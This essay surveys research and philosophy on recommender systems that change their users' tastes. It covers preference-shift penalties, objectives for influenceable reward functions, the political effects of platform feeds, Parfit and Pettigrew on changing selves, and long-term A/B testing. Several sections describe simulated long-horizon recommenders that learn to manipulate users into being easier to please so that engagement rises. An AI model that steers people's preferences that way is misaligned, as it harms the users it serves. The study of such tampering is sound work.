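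The second step is to simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. The model estimates Ruth's present tastes from her history, the new recommender offers her a list, and the model picks an item she would be likely to choose from it. The model adds that choice to her history and repeats the process. Running the simulation many times gives a range of tastes she might have after using the new recommender for some time.

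The third step is to define some shifts as safe, because predicting a change doesn't establish whether it is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points: the tastes Ruth has at the start, and the tastes she would develop if the app chose its recommendations at random, which they call "natural preference shifts".

The last step is to train the recommender with a penalty for departing from those reference points. In practice, the system scores every item Ruth chooses three times and adds up the results:

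Score = value to Ruth as the system has made her + value to Ruth as she was at the start + value to Ruth as she would be after random recommendations

If the app turns her into a true-crime fan, a true-crime clip will score high on the first term and low on the other two. The system can still get a high score by showing her things that all three versions of her would like.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could check the estimates against users' real preferences only in simulation. The simulated users gradually came to like whatever they expected the app to show them. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users towards those tastes. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 runs.

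| Value judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-run system | Short-sighted system with penalty | Long-run system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The user's tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run system produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. But judged by users' original tastes, what they chose had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system caused a smaller shift of the same kind. The penalty largely corrected the long-run system but reduced its engagement by about 30%. Few companies would call this loss slight, as Carroll and colleagues do.

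The penalised system scored well partly because the researchers trained it to maximise the same three quantities they judged it by. In a more demanding test, they trained it using only the learned model of users, as a real company would have to. It still scored 15.52 in total with the simulated users themselves, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised system trained the same way. The learned model estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, but ranked the two systems correctly.

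The method also protects a narrow kind of preference. Carroll and colleagues define a preference as whatever drives a person's choice at a given moment, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture long-term preferences. A system could leave Ruth's taste for gossip unchanged and still do nothing about her wish to play the guitar.

Choosing a baseline is a moral decision, although it looks technical. If the baseline is Ruth's initial tastes, the penalty applies to any change, whether a music app leads her to take up the guitar or a gossip app makes her lose interest in it. A random recommender allows for some change, but it isn't neutral. If half of the catalogue is gossip, half of a random feed will be too, and the baseline becomes the tastes Ruth would have after watching a lot of gossip. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the tastes she would develop if she knew about everything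 available and could take it all in, but no data on such a person exist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with scoring recommendations by a stored model of a user's interests. If someone became interested in politics independently of the feed, a system that still relied on their old interests would serve them poorly. The designer would need to know which changes in a user's interests the feed had caused. Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of giving a system no reason to change people's preferences, rather than a reason to preserve them, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

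### Eight ways to score a changing person

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask what a system should optimise if it knows exactly how a person's preferences will change. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. They use a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in. A state of mind, written θ (theta), includes tastes, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. They call this setting a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

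Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more, but he returns to his old self if it stops. The original Bob values the first video at −100, and the converted Bob values each later one at +100. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such videos, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so. No policy is best for both, which Carroll and colleagues call "normatively ambiguous".

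They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people into their first preferences |
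| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows the system to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Still allows harmful influence that pays at once |
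| Privileged reward | One version selected by the designer | Requires the designer to justify the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

A reinforcement-learning recommender that counts clicks roughly follows the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. With Bob, it loses 100 on the first video, breaks even on the second and is ahead by the third, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple settings with two possible states of mind, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the user if the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could.

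Final reward is more permissive still. Only the converted Bob's opinion counts, so one video is enough to justify the conversion.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out disliking the videos. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and if he somehow loses interest, it will draw him back in. This objective can also push people away from the initial preferences it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. The system encourages him to become a poet because he initially wants to be one, and it continues to do so after he has come to hate it.

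Planning only one step ahead would protect the original Bob, since the first video brings a loss of 100, but it wouldn't protect users from clickbait, which raises engagement today and lowers their trust in later recommendations. A system that looks further ahead can detect that loss of trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore remove the harmful influence of clickbait while making another kind of harmful influence worthwhile for the system, as in Bob's case.

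Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to permit influence only when it is clearly welcome. A policy passes if, for every θ the person could reach:

Expected value with the system ≥ expected value without it

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it couldn't make better for one version of the person without making things worse for another. A tutor could pass this test if every version of the student would be glad of the lessons. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this result may be a reason to reconsider building the system at all, though the test would rule out nearly every policy for most feeds.

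They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a welcome change. If the conspiracy videos were replaced with guitar lessons that Ruth dreads until she has had the first one, and all the numbers stayed the same, many people would want the system to go ahead. Designers therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise find it unclear what serving a person's preferences means once those preferences change. The formalism also can't directly express a wish about which preferences to have, such as Ruth's wish to want the clips less. Designers have to decide on other grounds which changed self has the better moral claim.

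### Habit and planning

Allcott and colleagues found signs of habit in their phone experiment, which suggest that a feed can also change how automatically people use it, even if their goals stay the same.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model a user with two ways of valuing an action. The habitual system learns from what has been rewarding before. The planning system works out where an action is likely to lead. The user acts on a mixture of the two:

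Value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

This β is unrelated to the one that measures present bias. A user with a low β acts mostly from habit. In the simulation, brief use of social media has a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use, which can have unpleasant after-effects. Out of habit, the user may keep going back for the quick reward even when planning would lead them to stay away.

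The recommender also has two parts. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user stays away from the content and loses one for prolonged use. Livella and colleagues compared this design with a recommender whose two parts were both rewarded for engagement, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

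When the recommender sought only engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly ended up overusing the platform, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Few users of either type settled into moderate use. Adding the part that discourages long sessions made moderate use more common, but over time many users left altogether, which companies would not want. Making the engagement-seeking part learn more slowly helped. Letting both parts learn from every interaction worked best, reducing overuse in all the groups and keeping moderate use more stable.

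The proposal has had encouraging results in simulations, but nobody has tried it on people. In the model, "addicted" means choosing short-term rewards too often and isn't a diagnosis. The researchers decided in advance which states counted as healthy. A real platform would have to infer this from behaviour, which might look the same in an addicted user and in a lonely person enjoying an evening online.

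### Evidence from real platforms

Most research on whether feeds change people concerns politics. Audits, which record what a platform recommends, have produced mixed results. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of one audit, as saying that people who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, describe an audit with 100,000 automated accounts that found YouTube directing right-wing users to extreme videos. In another audit, an account's extremist history soon stopped affecting its recommendations once it switched to moderate videos. Automated accounts have no tastes to change, so audits that use them cannot show how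 a feed affects people.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a website that looked like YouTube and used real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. Participants watched or skipped a first video and then repeatedly chose from four more. One version of the site mostly offered videos from the same political side as the previous video, while the other offered an equal mix. The slanted recommendations affected what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes in the short term.

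This is good evidence against the idea that a single session can radicalise an ordinary viewer. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that participants watched for 23 minutes on average, so the evidence about a year of use is weak. The researchers say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on unusually susceptible people.

The longer experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effect when they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. But turning off a ranking system may not undo the effects it has already had. If a year of recommendations has made Ruth a gossip fan, she will still be one on the day they end.

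Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among users already on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy views and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Among users already on the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither switch changed party allegiance or hostility between parties.

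The researchers think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and those who switched to it began to follow more of these activists. By the end, a chronological feed of the accounts they followed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the comparison group's. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept the accounts they had. In this feedback loop, a recommendation changes a user's behaviour, which then shapes what the user sees, even without the algorithm.

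The explanation is plausible but not certain. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study compares different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen to avoid the default, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. The result also comes from only one platform under one owner.

Researchers can also shift attitudes on purpose. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Five alternative rankings added or promoted material such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, they reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between people's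 feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the amount it has grown every two and a half years, on average, in recent decades. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

These effects are small, but the experiment may understate what a platform could do, because it didn't reach people's phones and left everyone else's feed unchanged. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, raises the same concern about experiments on Facebook and Instagram, since changing a feed also changes how people interact with each other. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, creators would make different posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing how ranking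 and behaviour affect each other. In a controlled experiment, combining personalised ranking with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarised and their consumption more extreme.

None of these studies measured whether a feed changes what people find entertaining. Political views may be harder to shift than a taste for gossip, because people have often held them for years and hear about politics from many other sources. The field experiments also didn't compare short-sighted systems with ones that optimise users' behaviour over a long period. Kasirzadeh and Evans's tampering strategy therefore remains a prediction about real platforms. To test it, a company would have to vary how far ahead its recommender plans, then follow its users' tastes for months.

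## Which future self counts when preferences change

Even a company that could predict how each feed would change Ruth would have to decide whether to follow her present opinion of the change or the one she would hold afterward. Suppose the app can fill her evenings for the next year mostly with clips or mostly with guitar lessons. Today she rates the year of clips 3 out of 10 and the year of lessons 7. After a year of clips, she would love them and rate the year 9. After a year of lessons, her ear would have improved more than her playing, so she would hear all her mistakes and rate the year 6.

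The app should show lessons if only Ruth's present opinion counts (7 to 3), but clips if only the opinion of the Ruth it produces counts (9 to 6). Ruth gave all four scores after careful thought on calm Saturday mornings, so the advice to trust reflection over impulse doesn't settle which opinion should count.

### How closely a person is connected to her later self

One answer is that Ruth should care equally about every part of her life, because all of it is hers. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a person's feelings a year from now should matter as much to them as their feelings in the next minute, if they could be equally sure of both. Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this view relies on a mistaken idea of what makes someone the same person over time.

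Parfit thinks that being the same person consists only in physical and psychological relations, with no deeper fact behind them. The psychological relations include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a character trait. Parfit calls these direct links "connectedness", which comes in degrees. "Continuity" is an overlapping chain of such links. Ruth may remember nothing of a certain day when she was nine, but she remembered it the next day, and each day since then she has remembered the day before. Continuity can therefore last a whole life even if few direct links remain between childhood and old age.

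In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) compares a person's life to the history of a nation. Medieval and post-imperial England are both England, but we learn little from that about how much they have in common, and it can be useful to speak of them as successive nations. In the same way, people can speak of their earlier and later selves when their character or ideals have changed a great deal. Parfit means this as a way of describing weak connections between parts of a life, and doesn't claim that several people take turns in one body.

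Connectedness is one reason people have to care about their own future. Parfit concludes that a person can rationally care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow, because they will be less connected to their later self. Unlike present bias, this discount hardly applies to the near future, because a person is almost as connected to their self next month, and perhaps next year, as to their self tomorrow.

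Ruth therefore can't treat the person she will be next year as a near stranger. A year of watching clips may change how she spends her evenings, but she will keep her memories, her friends and most of her character. The idea of a distant later self applies better to a teenager whose feeds will influence them for twenty years.

Parfit gives the example of a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. Parfit thinks such a choice is morally wrong, even though we can't always call it irrational, because it would be wrong to impose the risk of a painful early death on anyone else. Future selves, like future generations, "have no vote" in the present choices that can harm them. This strengthens the case for paternalism, since the boy can no longer reply that he is harming only himself. Parfit accepts that the usual objections to paternalism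 still apply, namely that people do better to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders may not know what counts as a mistake.

Comparing a future self to another person also makes present sacrifices harder to justify. Parfit imagines a child who must bear some hardship for a greater benefit in adult life. Most people would call this fair because the same person gets the benefit. If the child and the adult are only weakly connected, it starts to look like making one person suffer for another's benefit. A parent who forced a miserable child through years of guitar practice would then need a better justification than "you'll thank me later". Parfit also describes a different response, which is to care less about who receives benefits and more about their total size.

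None of this settles Ruth's case. After a year of watching clips, she will be delighted with them, unlike the smoker's later self, who will be ill and wish he had never started.

### When the judge changes too

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied choices that change the person who makes them. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes the two definitions Paul's work relies on. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it substantially revises their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. Becoming a parent can do both. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) adds that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they have, and that people's higher-order preferences may change as well. Ruth's second-order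 desires therefore can't be relied on as a neutral standard for choosing between her present and future tastes, because a year of clips might change those desires too.

Feeds rarely involve a single momentous decision, so a closer parallel is the case of Aneri in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job allows a little more independence and suits her present values better. But people's values tend to adapt to their work, and as a police officer she would come to care more about conformity. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her current ones. Unlike Ruth, who just opens an app every evening, Aneri knows that she is making this choice.

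By Sunstein and Thaler's standard, a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This works well if Ruth's tastes stay the same. A midnight reminder meets the standard if she is glad of it in the morning. But Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the standard gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with whichever choice they made.

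The same thing can happen with Ruth's feed. Suppose that after a year of clips she would rate the alternative year of lessons only 2, and that after a year of lessons she would rate the year of clips only 1. She would be glad of whichever feed the app chose, so both feeds pass.

A user who is asked later may even approve of a change she firmly opposed beforehand. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) describes a case in which a government nudges someone who wants to remain childless into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, but only because it changed their values.

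For difficult cases, Sunstein (2024) suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people usually select when they actively choose. A company could let volunteers try both feeds for a month each and pick one. Their choices would be better evidence than a survey of people who had only seen clips, but they wouldn't show whether Ruth resembles the majority, and the trial itself might change the volunteers' tastes. Paul and Sunstein also think measures of welfare may resolve some of these cases, though they see serious questions about whether very different goods can be compared.

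Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. Bykvist argues that the choice should depend on how you would feel about each life while leading it, and that your feelings about the life you didn't lead are irrelevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if you married you would rate marriage 4 and single life 6, while if you stayed single you would rate single life 7 and marriage 9. On this view you should stay single, even though you would then prefer marriage, because you would rate the life you led 7 rather than 4.

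Under this principle, Ruth's 2 and 1 don't count because they are opinions about years she didn't have, which leaves 9 for clips and 6 for lessons. Her present 3 still counts for the first weeks of clips, when she would be leading that life and disliking it, but those weeks would make little difference if her tastes changed quickly and permanently. The principle works well for marriage, but it seems to imply that the app should turn Ruth into a gossip fan.

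### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change the values on which the decision depended. Pettigrew's solution treats a person rather like a group, with the present self deciding on behalf of the past and future selves as well as itself. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, had similarly described the most prudent life as one in which a person always coordinates and satisfies past, present and future desires as well as possible.

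In Pettigrew's method, each self that would exist in a possible life gives that whole life a score. The chooser multiplies each score by a weight for that self and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two Ruths to consider, and the one the feed produces gets a weight of w, leaving 1 − w for the present one:

Clips = 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w

Lessons = 7(1 − w) + 6w = 7 − w

| Weight of the resulting Ruth | Clips | Lessons | Better choice |
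|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 7.00 | Lessons |
| 1/4 | 4.50 | 6.75 | Lessons |
| 1/2 | 6.00 | 6.50 | Lessons |
| 4/7 | 6.43 | 6.43 | Tie |
| 3/4 | 7.50 | 6.25 | Clips |
| 1 | 9.00 | 6.00 | Clips |

Clips win once the later Ruth gets more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57%. Weighting the two Ruths equally favours lessons, but weighting every year of her life equally may not. If she counts one year with her present tastes and two with her new ones, the later Ruth gets 2/3 of the weight and clips win. If she also counts the ten years she has already wanted to play the guitar, and her tastes were the same throughout, she would have to enjoy the clips for about fifteen years before they won.

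Pettigrew offers no formula for the weights, but he holds that every self should get some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made a sacrifice, like the Ruth who saved up for the guitar, may deserve more, and so may future selves whom the decision particularly affects. Within these limits, people may favour the selves they identify with or treat all of them alike. Two sensible people with the same scores could therefore choose different feeds. Since the weights are for each person to choose, a company that set w at 0.6 for all its users would be making that choice for them.

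The method does help in cases where requiring people to approve of a change both before and after it happens would not protect them. Pettigrew describes a person who values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, but who after adopting would value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, but adopting would leave them with a life they value very little. If the present self has 3/4 of the weight, parenthood is worth 99 and childlessness 120, so nobody should nudge this person to adopt.

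With the same weights, Pettigrew accepts a nudge in the opposite case, where someone values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8 but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. The weighted scores are 38 for parenthood and 12 for childlessness. This result depends almost entirely on the 128, since parenthood would win even if the future self had only a little over 1/30 of the weight.

### Making people easy to please

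The main objection to a rule that serves the resulting self is that a company gets as much credit for making Ruth easier to please as for finding her better videos. The objection applies to the year of clips, which Ruth rates 9 because she now loves gossip and has stopped caring about the guitar, though the clips are no better than before.

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have adjusted to a person's circumstances. The usual worry is about deprived people who stop wanting what they can't have, such as someone who stops wishing for an education because none is available. Ruth's alternatives all remain available, but they may seem dull to her after enough clips. If so, the company could learn little from her satisfaction about what she had lost.

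Giving the present self some weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the resulting Ruth has a weight of 1/4, she must score clips above 18 for them to win, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. With scores capped at 10, clips can win only if her weight is above 1/2. But Pettigrew's scores have no cap, so a company that could make its users enthusiastic enough could make clips win however small the resulting self's weight, as long as it is above zero.

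A ceiling would also need a justification. The calculation assumes that a 9 from the gossip fan represents more satisfaction than a 6 from the guitarist, but the guitarist may simply have become a harsher judge. Schelling's doubt about measuring gains and losses between two selves applies here, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter of the book to such comparisons.

Being glad of a choice later can be a poor reason to make it, even when the gladness is completely sincere. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah can try for a baby now or wait three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she goes ahead, she will love that child and prefer them to any other she could have had. She will be glad she didn't wait, but that gives her no reason to go ahead now. Likewise, Ruth would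 give a year of clips a 9, but this is mostly evidence that people who have become fond of clips like watching them.

The 9 shouldn't be ignored altogether. Once Ruth has become a gossip fan, those are her tastes, and an app that kept pushing guitar lessons because she used to want them would serve her badly. A company could respect people's existing tastes, however they got them, without treating the satisfaction of future tastes as a reason to create them. The 9 would then be a reason to show Ruth gossip clips next year, but not to turn her into a gossip fan this year. However, a company that applied this rule to every change would also have to disregard the pleasure Ruth might get from music she hasn't yet learned to like, so the company would need some way to tell acceptable changes from others.

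### Three tests for an acceptable change

The simplest test is whether the present self would endorse the change. In an example from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, his tastes will gradually come to match hers, which he would welcome. A recommender that added a few comedies to Giang's feed would help him change in a way he already wants. Ruth does not want to become a gossip fan, so the year of gossip clips fails the test.

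People can endorse changes that turn out badly, though. Cheragh wants to write a novel, but writing it will raise her literary standards so much that her own book will disappoint her. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. The test also depends on what the present self can imagine, and she may not be able to imagine tastes she has never encountered.

Another possibility is to judge the change by how it comes about. A friend who plays Ruth a record and tells her what to listen for is persuading her, while an app that shows her gossip whenever she is too tired to resist it is doing what Hausman and Welch call shaping. Pettigrew thinks it also matters who does the influencing. A government that nudges people into new values is abusing its power, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools, even if people approve of their new values afterwards.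 Pettigrew suggests the same may hold for any actor with great power over a person's life. A video app has far less power than a government, and Ruth can delete it. But it chooses much of what she sees every night, and she can't easily find out what it left out.

Pettigrew makes an exception for steering people towards ends they would have set for themselves if they had thought about it. The evidence that someone would have set those ends would usually be statistical, for instance that nearly everyone with certain characteristics chooses them. Recommender companies have plenty of such statistics but can misread them, as in Brown's example of Farah, whose feed treated her as a conservative Muslim mainly because of where she lived.

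Whether a process is fair doesn't determine whether its result is good. Honest conversation with friends can leave someone with narrow or miserable tastes, while many adults are grateful for piano lessons their parents forced on them. A company that passes this test has done nothing underhand, but it may not have helped Ruth.

The remaining test is whether a person keeps a taste after learning where it came from. Pettigrew connects this idea with the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. Nobody forms their ends entirely alone, since everyone starts with values from family, friends and the media. Dworkin holds that people can still be autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they were formed.

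If the app tells Ruth that it showed her gossip for a year because gossip fans stay longer, and she is appalled and loses interest, her taste fails the test. But she may laugh and say she's glad the app did it, in which case her taste passes. Farah's belief that she must be a conservative would probably fail once she learned what it was based on. Pettigrew points out that the person whom the government nudged into adopting would pass, because they love their child and endorse the values they now have. The test can detect tastes that depend on a false belief, but it is much worse at detecting influence that has also changed the standards a person uses to reflect. A company might therefore pass more easily the more thoroughly it had changed the user.

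The third test therefore shouldn't be enough by itself. The year of clips fails the first two, and Ruth's later approval doesn't make up for that. The guitar lessons pass the first because she already wants to learn, and they can pass the others if the app discloses why it shows them. The tests give different results for changes that happen fairly but that the present self wouldn't have asked for.

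### Room for growth and discovery

Many good changes are like this. At fourteen, Ruth might have been happy to hear one boy band for the rest of her life, and a system that judged everything by her tastes at that age would never have led her to the guitar. Her present scores for unfamiliar things are also partly guesses. If playing in a band is epistemically transformative, she can't fully know what it is like until she has done it.

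Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul describes discovery as part of an authentic life. For Paul, learning what it is like to live with the effects of one's choices, including the new preferences that result, has value even when the choices bring hardship. Because the passage is about the effects of a person's own choices, it offers less support to a company that changes people's tastes without their knowledge.

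Parfit also thinks that losing some connection to an earlier self can be welcome. If hypnosis cured someone of untidiness, laziness and a fear of flying, they would be less connected to their earlier self and probably pleased about it. But a person whose life gets its meaning from socialism and Wagner would dread becoming a Conservative who hates Wagner. For Parfit, the value of one's relation to a later person depends both on how close the connection is and on what one thinks of that person's features. This view allows for improvements that Ruth can already recognise, such as becoming more patient, but it doesn't help her with those she would recognise only afterwards.

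Loyalty to an earlier self can also become oppressive. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent. Years later, he asks for her consent. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

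Parfit finds the young man's request understandable, but it depends on the man seeing his ideals as essential to who he is. Ruth's taste in videos is hardly that important to her. If she asked for more guitar and less gossip in January and calmly changed her mind in December, most people would expect the app to follow her newer request. Parfit notes that most of us think a person who is thinking clearly can always release others from commitments made to them.

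The app can usually help Ruth discover new music without trying to change her tastes. It can show her a jazz guitarist a few times and stop if she isn't interested. If she dislikes the music, she has lost a few minutes. If she likes it, she can ask for more, and her opinion guides each further step. The app doesn't have to predict who she will become or count the enthusiasm of a future self who doesn't yet exist. Showing her jazz every night for a year against her wishes, in the hope that she would come to like it, would need a much stronger justification. Her own request could provide one, for example if she signed up for a course knowing that the first months would be dull.

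## Training on return visits and other delayed outcomes

When the app shows Ruth a jazz guitarist, her reaction that evening is weak evidence of whether the suggestion did her any good. She might watch to the end and forget it, or stop after a minute and go looking for the album a week later. Many companies therefore try to judge recommendations by what happens weeks or months later, especially by retention.

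Training on return visits looks promising for serving the long-term self. An impulse can carry Ruth from one clip to the next at midnight, but she has to decide again the next day whether to open the app. Companies also have reasons to train this way. Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it.

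### Delay, noise and credit

Suppose Ruth sees 200 videos a week and after two months is opening the app twice as often. The company has one result and about 1,700 recommendations that might have contributed to it. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *PrefRec* that nobody can know which recommendation made a user visit more often. By the time the company sees the result, Ruth's interests may also have changed.

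The effects are also tiny. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, a 2025 paper on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, describes a gain of about 0.02% in retention as highly significant at that scale. By the usual statistical formula, if a better ranking raised the share of an app's users who return in a given week from 50% to 50.05%, a company would need about 16 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, ran a two-month test with around 12 million users in each group, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). The new ranking favoured Pins that people were likely to save and revisit, and clicks on revisited Pins rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%.

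### Waiting for the result

The most direct method is to keep two groups of users on different versions for months and compare them. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) developed a way to do this, described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, to test whether bad advertisements teach people to ignore all advertisements. If one group sees more advertisements than the other, its clicks depend both on the current page and on what people have learned from earlier pages. To separate these effects, the researchers showed both groups identical pages after the test ended. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen during the test.

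Hohnhold and colleagues also drew a fresh set of users every day so that they could get results before a study ended. They gave these users the new version for that day only and compared them with people who had been seeing it for weeks. The studies usually lasted about three months. The results led Google to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

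Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment had a similar structure, since they kept measuring use after the bonus payments stopped. If the company gave Ruth the same feed as everyone else after her year of gossip, it could also use this design to measure how that year had changed her, though not to establish whether the change was welcome.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about such tests, and lists several cases in which the early result pointed the wrong way.

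| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking, including one against clickbait | After a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, people were less active |
| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

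In all three cases, a company that waited would have chosen the version with less junk. But the experts agreed that such reversals are rare. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers couldn't find any significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction.

That is reassuring for companies, but less so for users. Two months is a short time to change someone's tastes, and companies rarely continue a test that starts badly, so they seldom learn whether the results would have improved. Retention also responds slowly. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in ranking on social media takes around a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds smoothly, a one-week test would detect about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

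### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year and can't let each one run for months. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from several early ones. The company uses old records to learn how early behaviour relates to the late outcome, then applies that relationship to the early results of a new test. Suppose that in the old records, each extra visit in a user's first week goes with eight more over the next six months. If a new ranking raises first-week visits by 0.05 per person, the index predicts 0.4 extra visits per person over those six months.

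*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this prediction:

- Nothing except the change itself makes the two groups differ systematically, which random assignment ensures.
- The early measures capture every way in which the change affects the late outcome.
- Early and late behaviour have the same relationship in the old records as in the new test.

The second assumption fails if people slowly lose trust in a feed while their first-week behaviour looks normal. Hidden causes can also make the figure of eight exaggerate what an extra visit achieves. For example, someone between jobs may visit often this week and for months afterwards because they have free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that when there are hidden causes, a change can raise early engagement while lowering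 long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Researchers at the music service Pandora compared predictions from ordinary records with the results of a 21-month advertising experiment, and found that the predictions were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

A surrogate can also stop working because a company acts on it. One of the experts gave the example of a platform that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise activity on day 7 without necessarily affecting activity on day 60.

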